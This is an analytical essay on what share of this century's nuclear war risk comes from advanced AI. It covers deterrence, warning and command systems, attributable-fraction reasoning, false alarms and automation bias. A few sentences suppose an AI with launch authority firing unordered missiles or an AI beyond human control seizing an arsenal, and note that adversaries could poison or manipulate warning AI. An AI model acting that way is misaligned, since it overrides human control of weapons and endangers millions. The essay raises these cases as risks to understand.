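# How much of this century's nuclear war risk runs through advanced AI

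## Nuclear deterrence and the arrival of advanced AI

Nuclear deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons, which nine states now have. It works only if enough weapons would survive an attack, warnings are accurate, leaders have time to think, and no state comes to believe that it would fare better in a war now than in one ten years from now. Advanced AI (artificial intelligence from today's frontier systems up to systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual work) could weaken all of these conditions, and could also strengthen some of them. AI's share of this century's nuclear war risk is separate from the size of the total risk, because a nuclear crisis can arise without AI, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did in 1962.

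### Deterrence and second strike

Nuclear deterrence depends on how many of a state's weapons would survive an attack. If an attacker can destroy them all in one strike, the state cannot retaliate, however large its arsenal was. But if even a few dozen warheads survive, and someone can still order their launch, the attacker has to expect to lose its own largest cities. Strategists call the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack second-strike capability. They use the term counterforce for attacks on an enemy's nuclear forces and command systems, rather than its cities.

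States spend heavily to keep this ability. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), name it as perhaps the most important reason nuclear-armed states keep modernising their arsenals. Britain keeps at least one missile submarine on patrol at all times, on the theory that an enemy cannot hit a submarine it cannot find. Russia and the United States have missile submarines too, but they also keep land-based missiles on high alert, ready to launch before incoming warheads arrive.

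Silos are the weak point because they do not move. Many modern missiles carry several warheads aimed at separate targets, and Kristensen and Korda point out that one such missile can destroy the missiles in up to ten silos. This gives an advantage to whoever shoots first. In a crisis, leaders who fear such a strike may feel pressure to launch before they lose their weapons, and opponents who realise this have more reason to fear a strike themselves. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) accordingly defines strategic stability as the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first or to build up a nuclear force.

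### From a sensor reading to a launch order

A missile that survives an attack is a deterrent only if a launch order can reach it. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of sensors, people, links and procedures that warns of an attack and carries launch orders. It is large and secret, and the American network alone has more than 200 separate programmes, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), the record of a workshop of nuclear and AI specialists.

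*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) describes the American warning procedure. Satellites watch for the hot exhaust of a missile launch, and radars watch for missiles in flight. When one sensor system reports a possible attack, operators at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) convene a Missile Display Conference and investigate. If they find that the report is false, the procedure ends. If a second sensor system corroborates it, NORAD calls a Threat Assessment Conference and states either high or low confidence that an attack is under way. High confidence leads to a Missile Attack Conference, which includes a briefing for the President and the Secretary of Defense. They then have to decide whether to launch before the "use-it-or-lose-it point", after which the incoming warheads could prevent a coordinated reply.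 The description relies on unclassified accounts of the 1980s and 1990s, so the details may have changed, and it assumes that the Russian procedure is roughly equivalent.

An attack by intercontinental missiles leaves at most half an hour for that decision. A missile launched from a submarine close to the coast can leave effectively none.

Launch on warning means firing after sensors report an incoming attack but before it lands. Barrett and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for acting on one family of sensors, either satellites or radar, and use "launch under attack" for waiting until both agree. Waiting for both filters out more false alarms but takes minutes that leaders may not have. The model assumes that both countries wait for both families of sensors in calm times and act on one in a crisis, which would make them most prone to error when they are most afraid. Whether the countries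 really behave this way is uncertain, and Barrett and colleagues suspect that some of the uncertainty is intentional, to complicate an enemy's planning.

Leaders can also decline to fire, ride out the attack and rely on whatever survives. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2016) argues that keeping hundreds of weapons ready for rapid launch significantly raises the risk of a mistaken, accidental or unauthorised attack and brings no appreciable benefit. Washington and Moscow have insisted for decades that high alert removes the temptation to strike their silos. Critics of high alert have the stronger argument as long as submarines stay hidden, because a state with a safe force at sea can wait and see. If submarines became easy to find, the case for waiting would be much weaker.

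### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental use

A nuclear war could begin in quite different ways, and AI would not affect them all alike. Barrett and colleagues define three:

- In a deliberate first attack, a state decides to attack on the basis of accurate information about the state of affairs.
- In an inadvertent attack, a state mistakenly concludes that it is under attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack.
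- In an accidental or unauthorised launch or detonation, safeguards or procedures fail and a weapon launches or explodes without direction from the country's leaders.

Real crises can mix deliberate choices with accidents. In brinkmanship, a state lets a situation become dangerous to frighten its opponent. The tactic works by raising the odds of an accident or a mistake.

Inadvertent war has the best-documented near misses. Operators have taken weather, wild animals, a faulty computer chip and a training tape loaded at the wrong time for signs of an attack. In 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated Oko warning system malfunctioned and reported an American missile attack; the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false. For an ordinary false alarm to end in war, the model of Barrett and colleagues requires several failures together, and in simplified form the yearly rate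 is

$$r = f \times p \times q$$

where $f$ is the number of false alarms per year that reach a Threat Assessment Conference, $p$ is the chance that such an alarm goes on to a Missile Attack Conference, and $q$ is the chance that leaders then launch. The total is the sum of this product for calm periods and for crises, with different values in each, plus some rarer routes, such as a terrorist nuclear explosion that looks like an attack by the other side.

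Because the terms multiply, halving any one of them halves the rate. Analysts disagree most about $q$ in calm periods. Some assume that no leader would believe an alarm outside a crisis, while Barrett and colleagues allow some chance of it in their main case and test the other assumption separately. If no leader would believe such an alarm, all of the risk from false alarms arises during crises, and the frequency of crises matters as much as the quality of the sensors.

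### The nuclear world in late 2026

Kristensen and Korda estimate that the world had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, 4,012 were deployed with missiles and aircraft, and between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. The table gives their stockpile estimates for every country except the United States and Britain. The American figure comes from *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START*, an article in the Polish defence publication Portal Obronny that cites the Council on Foreign Relations, and the British figure is the total minus the other eight.

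| State | Warheads in stockpile | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | about 4,400 | Replacing Soviet-era forces, with long delays |
| United States | about 3,700 | Replacing missiles, submarines and bombers, with long delays |
| China | about 620 | Growing faster than any other |
| France | about 290 | President Macron ordered an increase in March 2026 |
| United Kingdom | about 225 | Government has raised its ceiling to 260 |
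| India | about 190 | Growing slowly |
| Pakistan | about 170 | Stable, but accumulating fissile material |
| Israel | about 90 | Stable; Israel does not acknowledge the arsenal |
| North Korea | about 60 | Has material for at least 30 more |

China is the main change. It had about 600 warheads a year earlier and around 200 in 2020, and Kristensen and Korda estimate that it now has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. It is also building an early-warning system and a missile posture closer to the American and Russian ones. SIPRI notes in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that even 1,000 Chinese warheads by 2030 would be only about a quarter of either the Russian or the American stockpile, so the common description of China's arsenal as a third superpower arsenal is exaggerated.

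For the first time in more than half a century, no treaty limits the two largest nuclear arsenals. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It expired on 5 February 2026. Inspections had stopped in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). President Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if Washington did the same. President Trump did not take up the offer and wanted a new treaty that included China. China refuses to join, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. Portal Obronny adds a reason that better terms would not remove. A state with a small arsenal and a promise not to strike first depends on hiding its weapons, and the openness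 that a verified treaty requires would help its enemies target them.

Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to a Reuters account in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council had used the same words in January 2022, to little effect. The European Council on Foreign Relations, in *From declaration to feasibility*, is more hopeful about smaller steps. The United States and Russia still carry out several Cold War risk-reduction measures, including an agreement to notify each other before missile launches. China has such an agreement with Russia but not with the United States, though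 it voluntarily notified Washington of missile tests into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. A three-way notification agreement would remove one cause of false alarms, though it would not limit the size of arsenals.

The danger extends beyond these three. In May 2025 India used conventional weapons to strike Pakistani air and missile bases that analysts believe have nuclear missions. Both sides took care to keep the fighting conventional, but Pakistan still had to judge what India intended by the strikes.

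### Frontier AI in late 2026

AI systems have meanwhile improved so quickly that some tests can no longer measure them reliably. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in the time a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the limit of what METR's tasks can reliably measure. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level on its own scale of cyber capability. Open-ended work is harder for these systems. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues found that AI agents could do all the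 engineering on unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results. Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that does most intellectual work about as well as skilled people, differ widely. In July 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus pointed to October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives a median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for forecasters with strong track records, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since the institute requires AI to beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. On any of these dates, about two thirds or more of the years from now to 2100 would come after AGI.

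### The question and the channels

How much of the risk of nuclear war between now and 2100 would be absent if AI stayed at its late-2026 level while rivalries, arsenals and everything else carried on? Armed forces would still have the AI they already use. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop broadly agreed that AI already has a place in parts of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), mainly early warning and signals processing. Surveys have produced estimates of the total risk, but very few published estimates separate out the part that comes from AI.

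AI could change the risk through the following channels:

- AI inside NC3 could produce a false alarm or miss a real attack, and officers under stress could trust its output over their own judgment, a tendency that Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, calls automation bias.
- AI that helps to find submarines and mobile missiles, or to break into command networks, could make a disarming first strike look possible.
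- States that fear for their forces could adopt launch on warning or build more warheads, and states without nuclear weapons could decide to acquire them.
- AI could speed up a conventional war and give leaders escalatory advice, so that a crisis reaches the nuclear threshold before anyone has found a way out.
- A state that expects AI to make its rival much stronger could choose preventive war, which means attacking now to avoid facing a stronger enemy later.
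- A state could sabotage or bomb a rival's AI project, and the retaliation could escalate to nuclear use.
- AI could also make nuclear war less likely, for example by catching false alarms, giving leaders more time to decide or helping inspectors to verify a treaty.

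## What it means to assign part of nuclear risk to AI

A simple way to define AI's share of nuclear war risk is to compare the risk we face with the risk if AI stayed at its late-2026 level. Dividing the risk among causes is still awkward, because AI would rarely be the only cause of a nuclear war. A war might need a long rivalry, a crisis and a faulty AI system, and might never happen if any of them were missing.

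### Direct risks and risk factors

Lists of the dangers facing humanity usually sort them by the direct cause of death, such as asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war or AI. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed another way of counting, borrowed from public health. Researchers who study the global burden of disease divide deaths among cancer, heart attacks and other illnesses, but they also ask how much illness would disappear if nobody smoked. Smoking contributes to many diseases, so no single row in a table of illnesses shows all the harm it does.

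Ord uses the term "risk factor" for something that makes a catastrophe more likely without being the catastrophe itself, much as smoking makes disease more likely. His main example is war between great powers. He guessed that eliminating it might remove as much as a tenth of all existential risk this century, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. He put the total at about one in six, so a tenth is about 1.7 percentage points, possibly more than all natural risks combined. These numbers are one person's guesses. The method also works for other kinds of catastrophe, and the reference entry *Existential risk factor* notes that researchers have used analogous concepts for human extinction and for futures with suffering on a vast scale.

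AI is mostly a risk factor for nuclear war, because the deaths would come from blast, fire and famine. In a chapter on military AI, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke considered whether AI could also itself cause a global catastrophe, which they took to mean at least a million deaths across several regions. The main candidate was swarms of autonomous weapons, but they judged such a catastrophe unlikely in the near term because production limits and high costs make swarms uncompetitive with the weapons of mass destruction that states already have. They saw significantly more danger in AI used in, around or against nuclear weapons. Their chapter covers present and near-term systems, not AGI.

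In some exceptional cases, most people would call AI the direct cause, such as if an AI system with launch authority fired missiles that no human had ordered, or if an AI beyond human control seized an arsenal. An AI catastrophe that involved no nuclear weapons would not be part of nuclear risk.

### The share as a comparison of two worlds

Let $P_{AI}$ be the probability of a nuclear war by 2100 if AI keeps advancing, and $P_0$ the probability if AI stays at its late-2026 level. AI's share of the risk is

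$$S = \frac{P_{AI} - P_0}{P_{AI}}$$

If the risk were 6% with advanced AI and 4% without it, AI's share of the risk would be (6 − 4)/6, or one third. (These numbers are only illustrative.) Epidemiologists call this ratio the population attributable fraction, and use it to state what share of lung cancer comes from smoking.

If AI raises the risk of nuclear war from 4% to 6%, it adds two percentage points, increases the risk by half, and accounts for a third of the total. AI would have to double the risk to account for half of it, and multiply it by ten to account for 90%. So when the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt tentatively guesses that AI accounts for most of the nuclear war risk over the next 30 years or so, he implies that AI more than doubles it.

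AI's share of nuclear risk also doesn't show how large the risk is. The share is one third whether AI raises the risk from 0.4% to 0.6% or from 4% to 6%. It can even grow while the total risk falls. If diplomacy cut the risk without AI from 4% to 1%, and AI still added two percentage points, the total would fall from 6% to 3%, but AI's share would double to two thirds.

$P_0$, the risk without advanced AI, has to be a judgement, because nobody can observe a century without advanced AI the way smoking researchers can observe non-smokers. There is also no past nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states to learn from. Small disagreements about $P_0$ change AI's share of the risk a lot. If everyone accepts a 6% risk with advanced AI, a person who puts $P_0$ at 5% attributes 17% of that risk to AI, and a person who puts it at 3% attributes 50%. Both probabilities also cover the whole period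 to 2100, and AI's effect would vary over that time, so a proper calculation has to go year by year.

The world without advanced AI would also change. Even with no further progress in AI, navies would keep buying better sonar and more drones, and some submarines would become easier to find. Any danger that would have arisen anyway belongs in $P_0$.

New evidence about a risk can also look like a change in the risk. In a later update to his book, Ord separates the two with an example from climate change. Cuts in emissions lowered the risk, whereas research on the climate's sensitivity to emissions gave evidence that the risk had always been lower than people feared. Suppose an AI tool finds an old software fault in a missile warning system. Estimates of nuclear risk should go up, but the fault predates the tool, so AI has not added to the risk. If engineers then repair the fault, AI has reduced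 the risk.

### Why shares can add up to more than 100%

Suppose China and the United States are fighting over Taiwan with conventional weapons. An AI-assisted warning system on one side mistakes a volley of conventional missiles for the start of a nuclear attack, and that side's leaders, who already expected one, launch their nuclear weapons. Officers would probably have dismissed the alarm in peacetime, and the war would have stayed conventional without the error. Because the catastrophe required both the error and the war, the formula assigns all of it to AI and also all of it to the war.

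The table extends the example to 100 imagined versions of this century, six of which contain a nuclear war. The numbers are again only illustrations.

| What the nuclear war required | Nuclear wars | Left without advanced AI | Left without a Taiwan war |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Taiwan war and an AI error | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A Taiwan war but no AI error | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 1 |

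AI's share is one third, because four of the six wars would still happen without it. Taiwan's share is five sixths. The two shares add up to 117% because each includes the two wars that needed both AI and Taiwan.

Each share correctly measures how much risk would go away if someone removed that cause and left everything else alone, but the shares can't be added together. If governments settled the Taiwan dispute and fixed the AI in their warning systems, they would prevent five wars in this example, not seven. Once they had settled the dispute, fixing the AI would prevent no further wars, so the value of one remedy depends on whether the other has already worked.

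The false-alarm model of Barrett and colleagues multiplies three terms, so setting any of them to zero brings the yearly rate to zero. By this measure, each term accounts for 100% of the risk, and together they account for 300%.

To get shares that add up to 100%, one can use the Shapley value, which averages the number of wars prevented by removing each cause over every order in which the causes could be removed. Removing AI first prevents two wars and removing it last prevents none, so AI's share is one war. Taiwan's share is four, and one war has neither cause. This is a reasonable way to divide blame, but it doesn't measure how many wars would disappear in a world without advanced AI, which is two.

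Shares can also add up to less than 100%. If the side losing the war over Taiwan had already decided to use a nuclear weapon the next day, the AI error would start the nuclear war a day early, and removing the error would not prevent it. AI's share of that nuclear war is therefore zero. The losing side's decision also gets zero, because the error would have started the nuclear war without it.

### Proximate causes and double booking

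Forecasting questions need a rule for which events count. One question from 2022 asked for the probability that nuclear weapons would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, a far higher bar than 10 million deaths. Deaths from a nuclear winter would count as well as deaths from the explosions. Nuclear weapons had to be either the direct cause or a "proximate cause", which was defined by a but-for test. They were a proximate cause if the event would not have happened, or would have been extremely unlikely, without their substantial involvement within the previous year. If the catastrophe would have been about as likely even had the weapons unexpectedly failed to work, they were not a proximate cause.

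The Taiwan war passes this test if enough people die. It would also pass the test for AI, because nobody would have launched without the warning system's error. A forecaster answering separate questions about nuclear and AI catastrophes would then count the war under both, and adding the two estimates would overstate the total danger. If the AI question covered only systems that escape human control, the same war would count only as nuclear risk.

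The one-year limit would matter even more for AI than for nuclear weapons. Suppose an advance in AI makes one country so strong that its rival attacks five years later, before the gap widens. AI caused that war by the counterfactual definition, but a one-year limit might well exclude AI's role. Such a limit covers errors in warning systems and bad advice in a crisis, but tends to miss slow changes in the balance of power.

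Published forecasts seldom separate these cases. In the 2022 tournament that Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute describe, superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) gave a 4% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100, a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 1.8% chance of a biological one. They put the total for all catastrophes at 9.05%. AI's share of nuclear risk can't be calculated from these figures, because the 4% may include nuclear wars that AI would cause, and the 2.13% may include some of the same wars.

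*Ragnarök Question Series* (Tamay, 2021) is a set of Metaculus questions about what the cause would be if a global catastrophe occurred, with a separate question for each cause. In October 2024 forecasters gave 9% to natural pandemics, 10% to climate change or geoengineering, 20.6% to "other risks", 26% to nuclear war and 35% to an AI failure. These five add up to 100.6%, even without bioengineering or nanotechnology. The excess could come from overlapping causes, or from inconsistency, because different people answered each question (368 on AI and apparently only 33 on "other risks"). By June 2026 the AI figure had dropped to 25%. Since the questions assume that some catastrophe happens, forecasters may have come to worry less about AI or more about something else.

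### Gross share and net effect

AI could also prevent nuclear wars. *Existential risk factor* uses the term "security factor" for something that makes a catastrophe less likely, the opposite of a risk factor. AI could be both at once, which leads to two different measures.

The gross share is the part of total nuclear risk that comes from AI's harmful effects, before counting its protective effects. One finds it by applying the formula to an imaginary world where AI does only harm. The net effect is the difference between total nuclear risk with and without advanced AI. Suppose again that the risk without advanced AI is 4%. AI's harmful effects raise it by three percentage points to 7%, and its protective effects lower it by one point to 6%. The gross share is 3/7, or 43%, and the net effect is an increase of two points. The one third in the first example was a net figure because it compared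 the two totals without separating AI's harmful effects from its protective ones.

The two measures can point in opposite directions. Suppose the risk without AI is 4%, AI's harmful effects add two percentage points, and its protective effects remove three, leaving a risk of 3%. AI's gross share is one third, two of the six points before the protective effects are subtracted, yet AI has made nuclear war less likely. Putting 4% and 3% into the formula gives minus 33%, which makes no sense as a part of a whole, so the net effect is clearer as a reduction of one percentage point.

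Whether the gross share or the net effect matters depends on the decision. A government that could ban AI from launch decisions and still use it to verify treaties should look at the gross share, because it can remove the harm and keep the benefit. A government considering whether to slow AI down altogether should look at the net effect, because it would lose the benefit along with the harm. Many cases lie in between. For example, software that helps inspectors count missiles in satellite images could also help an enemy find them.

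### How much the label "AI" covers

Critics of such comparisons object that AI is too broad a category to be assigned a share of the risk. Language models carry less risk than AI as a whole, and AI carries less than computers. The category could be widened all the way to subatomic particles, without which there would be no bombs, so whoever picks the category can make the share as large as they like.

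This objection applies especially to military AI. Maas and colleagues describe it as a broad family of techniques used for everything from logistics and training to cyber defence and early warning. They also point out that militaries have used self-guiding weapons since the acoustic homing torpedoes of the Second World War. If all automation counted as AI, the 1983 false alarm from the Soviet Oko system would count as an AI incident.

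The objection works against assigning a share of nuclear risk to "AI" in general, but it is much weaker when the counterfactual is a specific change. We can't usefully estimate what the risk would be if nobody had invented computers, because that would also remove modern missile guidance, modern warning systems and much of the economy. If the counterfactual is that AI stays at its late-2026 level, AI's share excludes Oko and the AI that armed forces already use, and includes whatever comes later. The counterfactual can also be a smaller change, such as keeping new AI out of warning systems or never developing AI that can track submarines. Each change has its own share of the risk, and because the causes overlap, these shares need not add up to the share for AI as a whole.

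A broader label generally raises the gross share of nuclear risk assigned to AI, but it also takes in more protective uses, so the net effect can shrink or change sign.

The critics also conclude that people should compare the cost-effectiveness of specific measures instead of the sizes of broad risks. They are right about spending decisions, because even if AI accounted for a third of nuclear risk, that third might be very hard to reduce, while some much smaller part might be cheap to remove. AI's share is more useful for correcting estimates of the total risk. Estimates based on the record since 1945 describe a world without advanced AI, so anyone who extends them to 2100 has to decide how much to add or subtract to account for it.

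## AI inside nuclear warning and command systems

AI is more likely to mislead the officers and leaders who decide whether to launch nuclear weapons than to launch the weapons itself, which is the most familiar fear. A warning passes from sensors to the officers who assess it, then to advisers and a leader, whose order goes to the crews who carry it out. Armed forces could use AI at any of these steps. The United States already does at some of them, so AI's share of the risk through these systems depends mostly on what armed forces add later.

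### From sensor data to a launch order

Machine learning (software that learns patterns from data instead of following rules people wrote) could pick out a missile's exhaust in satellite images or spot odd radar readings. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop reported that the United States uses older, rule-based AI to combine early-warning data from several command centres. They thought the country was probably exploring machine learning, but could not tell whether it was considering generative AI, the kind behind ChatGPT. Su and colleagues found nothing that directly ties AI to the early-warning system China is building.

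A warning system can report an attack that isn't happening, or miss a real one. Machine learning adds its own causes of error. It often does badly when conditions differ from those in its training data, as they might if an enemy used a new type of missile. An enemy could also corrupt the training data, or alter the input in ways that no person would notice but that change the output.

Officers then have to judge whether the report is true and what the enemy intends. AI could merge satellite, radar and intelligence reports into one picture, and perhaps estimate intent. Even if the picture is accurate, the way it is presented can mislead. The workshop's background papers give the hypothetical example of a green box on a screen with the words "missile fueling identified" and a flashing red one with "missile launch preparation detected". Both could describe the same activity, but the red box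 would make an attack seem much closer. The temptation to automate this judgment is greatest when officers have the least time to make it. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said that during the fighting of May 2025, Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming Indian cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues think this gives Pakistan a significant incentive to add AI.

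Staff could also use AI for advice, such as drafting war plans, choosing targets or predicting how an enemy would respond. The workshop's participants considered these uses riskier than early warning, because the stakes are high, reliable data is scarce and nobody can check the output in time. Kimball worries that an algorithm would give commanders under pressure a set of options without the less obvious ways out that people might think of. Some people who oppose automated launch still support using AI for advice. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) expects the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions to outweigh the benefits, but he wants the Pentagon to use language models to understand how crises escalate.

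As far as is publicly known, people still make the decision to use nuclear weapons in every nuclear-armed state. AI could give a leader more time to decide by finishing the analysis sooner. It could also reduce that time, because a quick and confident analysis encourages a quick decision. The participants added that other changes, such as changes in doctrine, could also gain time, and that nobody has compared their risks with those of AI. In December 2024 the commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, Sergei Karakaev, called it "currently impractical" to replace a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons. His forces were introducing AI to automate some routine operations, and he said they had not yet fully studied even that use.

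The last step is the order, where AI could help confirm who sent a message and keep links open when an enemy jams them. General Anthony Cotton, as head of US Strategic Command, saw value in it for secure communications. American officers describe their aim as "always/never": the weapons must always work when the president orders it, and never otherwise. An AI error could block a genuine order, which would weaken deterrence, or let a false one through, which could start a war.

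Observers disagree about how fast militaries are bringing AI into nuclear warning and command systems. Kimball, who runs an arms-control group and wants new restraints, describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to put AI into their command systems, including nuclear ones. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisited their 2024 article, which described both opportunities and risks in nuclear uses of AI. They now judge that these uses are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Work continues on some of them, such as protecting NC3 against cyberattack, but the department gives higher priority to planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work. According to the workshop's participants, much of the American network is too old to run modern AI, which supports Scharre and Depp's view, at least for the United States.

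That obstacle is temporary, because the United States has begun to modernise the network. The participants knew of no official guidance or measure for judging which uses of AI to allow. AI could also enter the network without anyone deciding to add it, as ordinary software comes to depend on it.

### Why most alarms would be false

A warning system can be very accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it reports an attack. Suppose a system detects 99.9% of real attacks and gives a false alarm only once in 10,000 checks, and that the chance of an attack under way at any given check is one in a million. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an alarm is real is

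$$\frac{0.999 \times 0.000001}{0.999 \times 0.000001 + 0.0001 \times 0.999999} \approx 0.0099$$

or about 1%. It is easier to see with whole numbers. In 100 million checks there would be about 100 real attacks, and the system would catch nearly all of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 100 of the 10,100 alarms would be real. If each check covered a day, the system would give a false alarm about once in 27 years. Its operators would have every reason to think it excellent, and the alarm would still almost certainly be false.

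The next table changes one assumption at a time. All the numbers are illustrative because the real error rates are secret and nobody knows the chance of an attack.

| Assumption | Chance that the alarm is real |
|---|---|
| The case above | 1% |
| The system catches every attack | 1% |
| The system gives one tenth as many false alarms | 9% |
| The chance of an attack is one in a thousand | 91% |
| A second, independent system also reports an attack | 99% |
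| A second system agrees, but repeats a tenth of the first one's false alarms | 9% |

Better detection would barely help, because the first system already misses so few attacks. Reducing false alarms would help, and AI might do that. But how likely an attack was before the alarm matters just as much, which is why crises are so dangerous. If leaders come to think an attack is a thousand times more likely than in peacetime, they should believe an alarm they would have dismissed a week earlier. If they are wrong and the real chance is still one in a million, they will believe an alarm that is 99% likely to be false.

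The last two rows show why shared errors matter. Agreement between independent systems is very strong evidence, which is why the American procedure is to seek confirmation from a second type of sensor. But two AI systems may be less independent than they look. If they share training data, an underlying model or a faulty data feed, both could make the same mistake, and officers would take their agreement for confirmation.

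On 9 November 1979, screens at several American command centres showed a large Soviet missile attack. The centres agreed because they were all receiving the same false data, which came from a simulated attack that had got into the live system. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no missiles, and dismissed the alarm within minutes.

When the Soviet Oko system raised a false alarm in September 1983, Stanislav Petrov reasoned that the United States would not begin a nuclear war with a handful of missiles. In effect, he applied Bayes' rule by judging such an attack so unlikely that a fault in the new system was a better explanation for the alarm.

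Both times, people could check the warning against something outside the failing system. In 1979 they had the raw sensor reports, and Petrov had his knowledge of how a war would probably start. An AI system that combined the sensor data, the intelligence and an estimate of enemy intent could leave an officer with nothing separate to check. Keeping the raw data available, along with officers who can read it, would avoid much of this danger but would give up some of the speed that makes AI attractive.

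### Trust in the machine and missing data

Petrov's case also shows how much depends on whether a person will contradict a machine. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement. In a background paper on this bias for the workshop, Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, argues that people rely on technology more when time is short and stakes are high, and that few officers would overrule an AI system that reported a nuclear launch. Officers who come to depend on the system could also lose the skill to check it. People who distrust a system may make the opposite mistake and ignore a correct warning.

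In most settings, operators trust automation because they have seen it succeed thousands of times. But every alarm of a nuclear attack since 1945 has been false, and alarms serious enough to reach a leader are so rare that hardly anyone gains experience in judging them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that automation bias may decline as people learn more about AI. That seems plausible for analysts who use it daily and see its mistakes, but less so for a president in a first nuclear crisis, who may know the system only from briefings.

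AI systems also suffer from the lack of experience. Engineers can train software to recognise a launch because states regularly test missiles and send up space rockets, but they have very little data on how governments behave in nuclear crises, and none on a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states. Su and colleagues expect this shortage to push developers towards large language models, which are trained on ordinary text. Aguirre warns that if developers use a language model to invent crises and train a second system on them, the second system's advice will repeat the first model's assumptions as if they were evidence. AI is therefore likely to be most reliable in detecting launches and least reliable in judging what an enemy intends, which is where leaders most need help.

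Users also can't easily find out why a system reached its conclusion. The Chinese scholar Lu Chuanying, whom Su and colleagues cite, expects this opacity to make people doubt a system's decisions in an emergency. Doubt may be safer than blind trust, but it could also leave a government unsure whether to believe a warning system it has paid for.

### Whether governments would delegate the launch decision

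Peter W. Singer, a political scientist who writes about military technology, argues in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, June 2026) that no government is likely to let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, now or in the future. He gives technical, political and military reasons.

The technical reasons are that enemies could manipulate the input and that no data exists for training a system to fight a nuclear war. Politically, Singer thinks leaders are far too self-confident to hand over the most important decision of their lives, or to follow a machine's advice against their own judgement. A democratic leader who proposed it would face a public outcry, and authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can authorize a launch.

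Armed forces want AI for fast conventional fighting, in which they must find moving targets, hit them and check the results thousands of times. But nuclear targets are mostly large, fixed and chosen in advance. Singer cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This is useful evidence about ordinary Chinese priorities, but the most secret projects might not appear in published requests.

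Singer is probably right about the near future, but his argument is weaker over a whole century because a state that fears losing its leaders in a sudden attack has a motive to delegate. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to pass launch orders to its missiles if an attack killed the leadership, although by most accounts a few duty officers still had to act. In 2024, two American analysts cited in the workshop's background papers argued that the United States needs a dead hand too. The motive to delegate would grow if AI made leaders and their communications easier to destroy.

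AI can matter a great deal without any authority to launch. A leader who would never take a machine's advice still depends on the warning system to know whether missiles are in the air. Suppose persuasive AI assessments led officers to pass on twice as many false alarms to the president, who was as likely as before to believe each one. In the false-alarm model of Barrett and colleagues, the yearly rate of mistaken war would double, even though the president kept sole control over launch. An AI system that filtered out half of the false alarms would halve the rate.

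Singer largely accepts this point. He concludes that AI makes nuclear war more likely through human decisions, by feeding arms races, causing misperception and enabling weapons that leave leaders less time to decide. He objects mainly to the attention that autonomous launch receives. He has a good case, because a promise never to automate the launch decision would not address most of the failures described above.

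### Promises of human control

Governments have mostly promised to keep humans in control of the decision to launch. In November 2024 presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Scharre and Depp call the Chinese commitment a "valuable first step". Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, notes that it addressed the fear of leaders handing their judgement to a machine. The commitment doesn't mention warning, assessment or advice.

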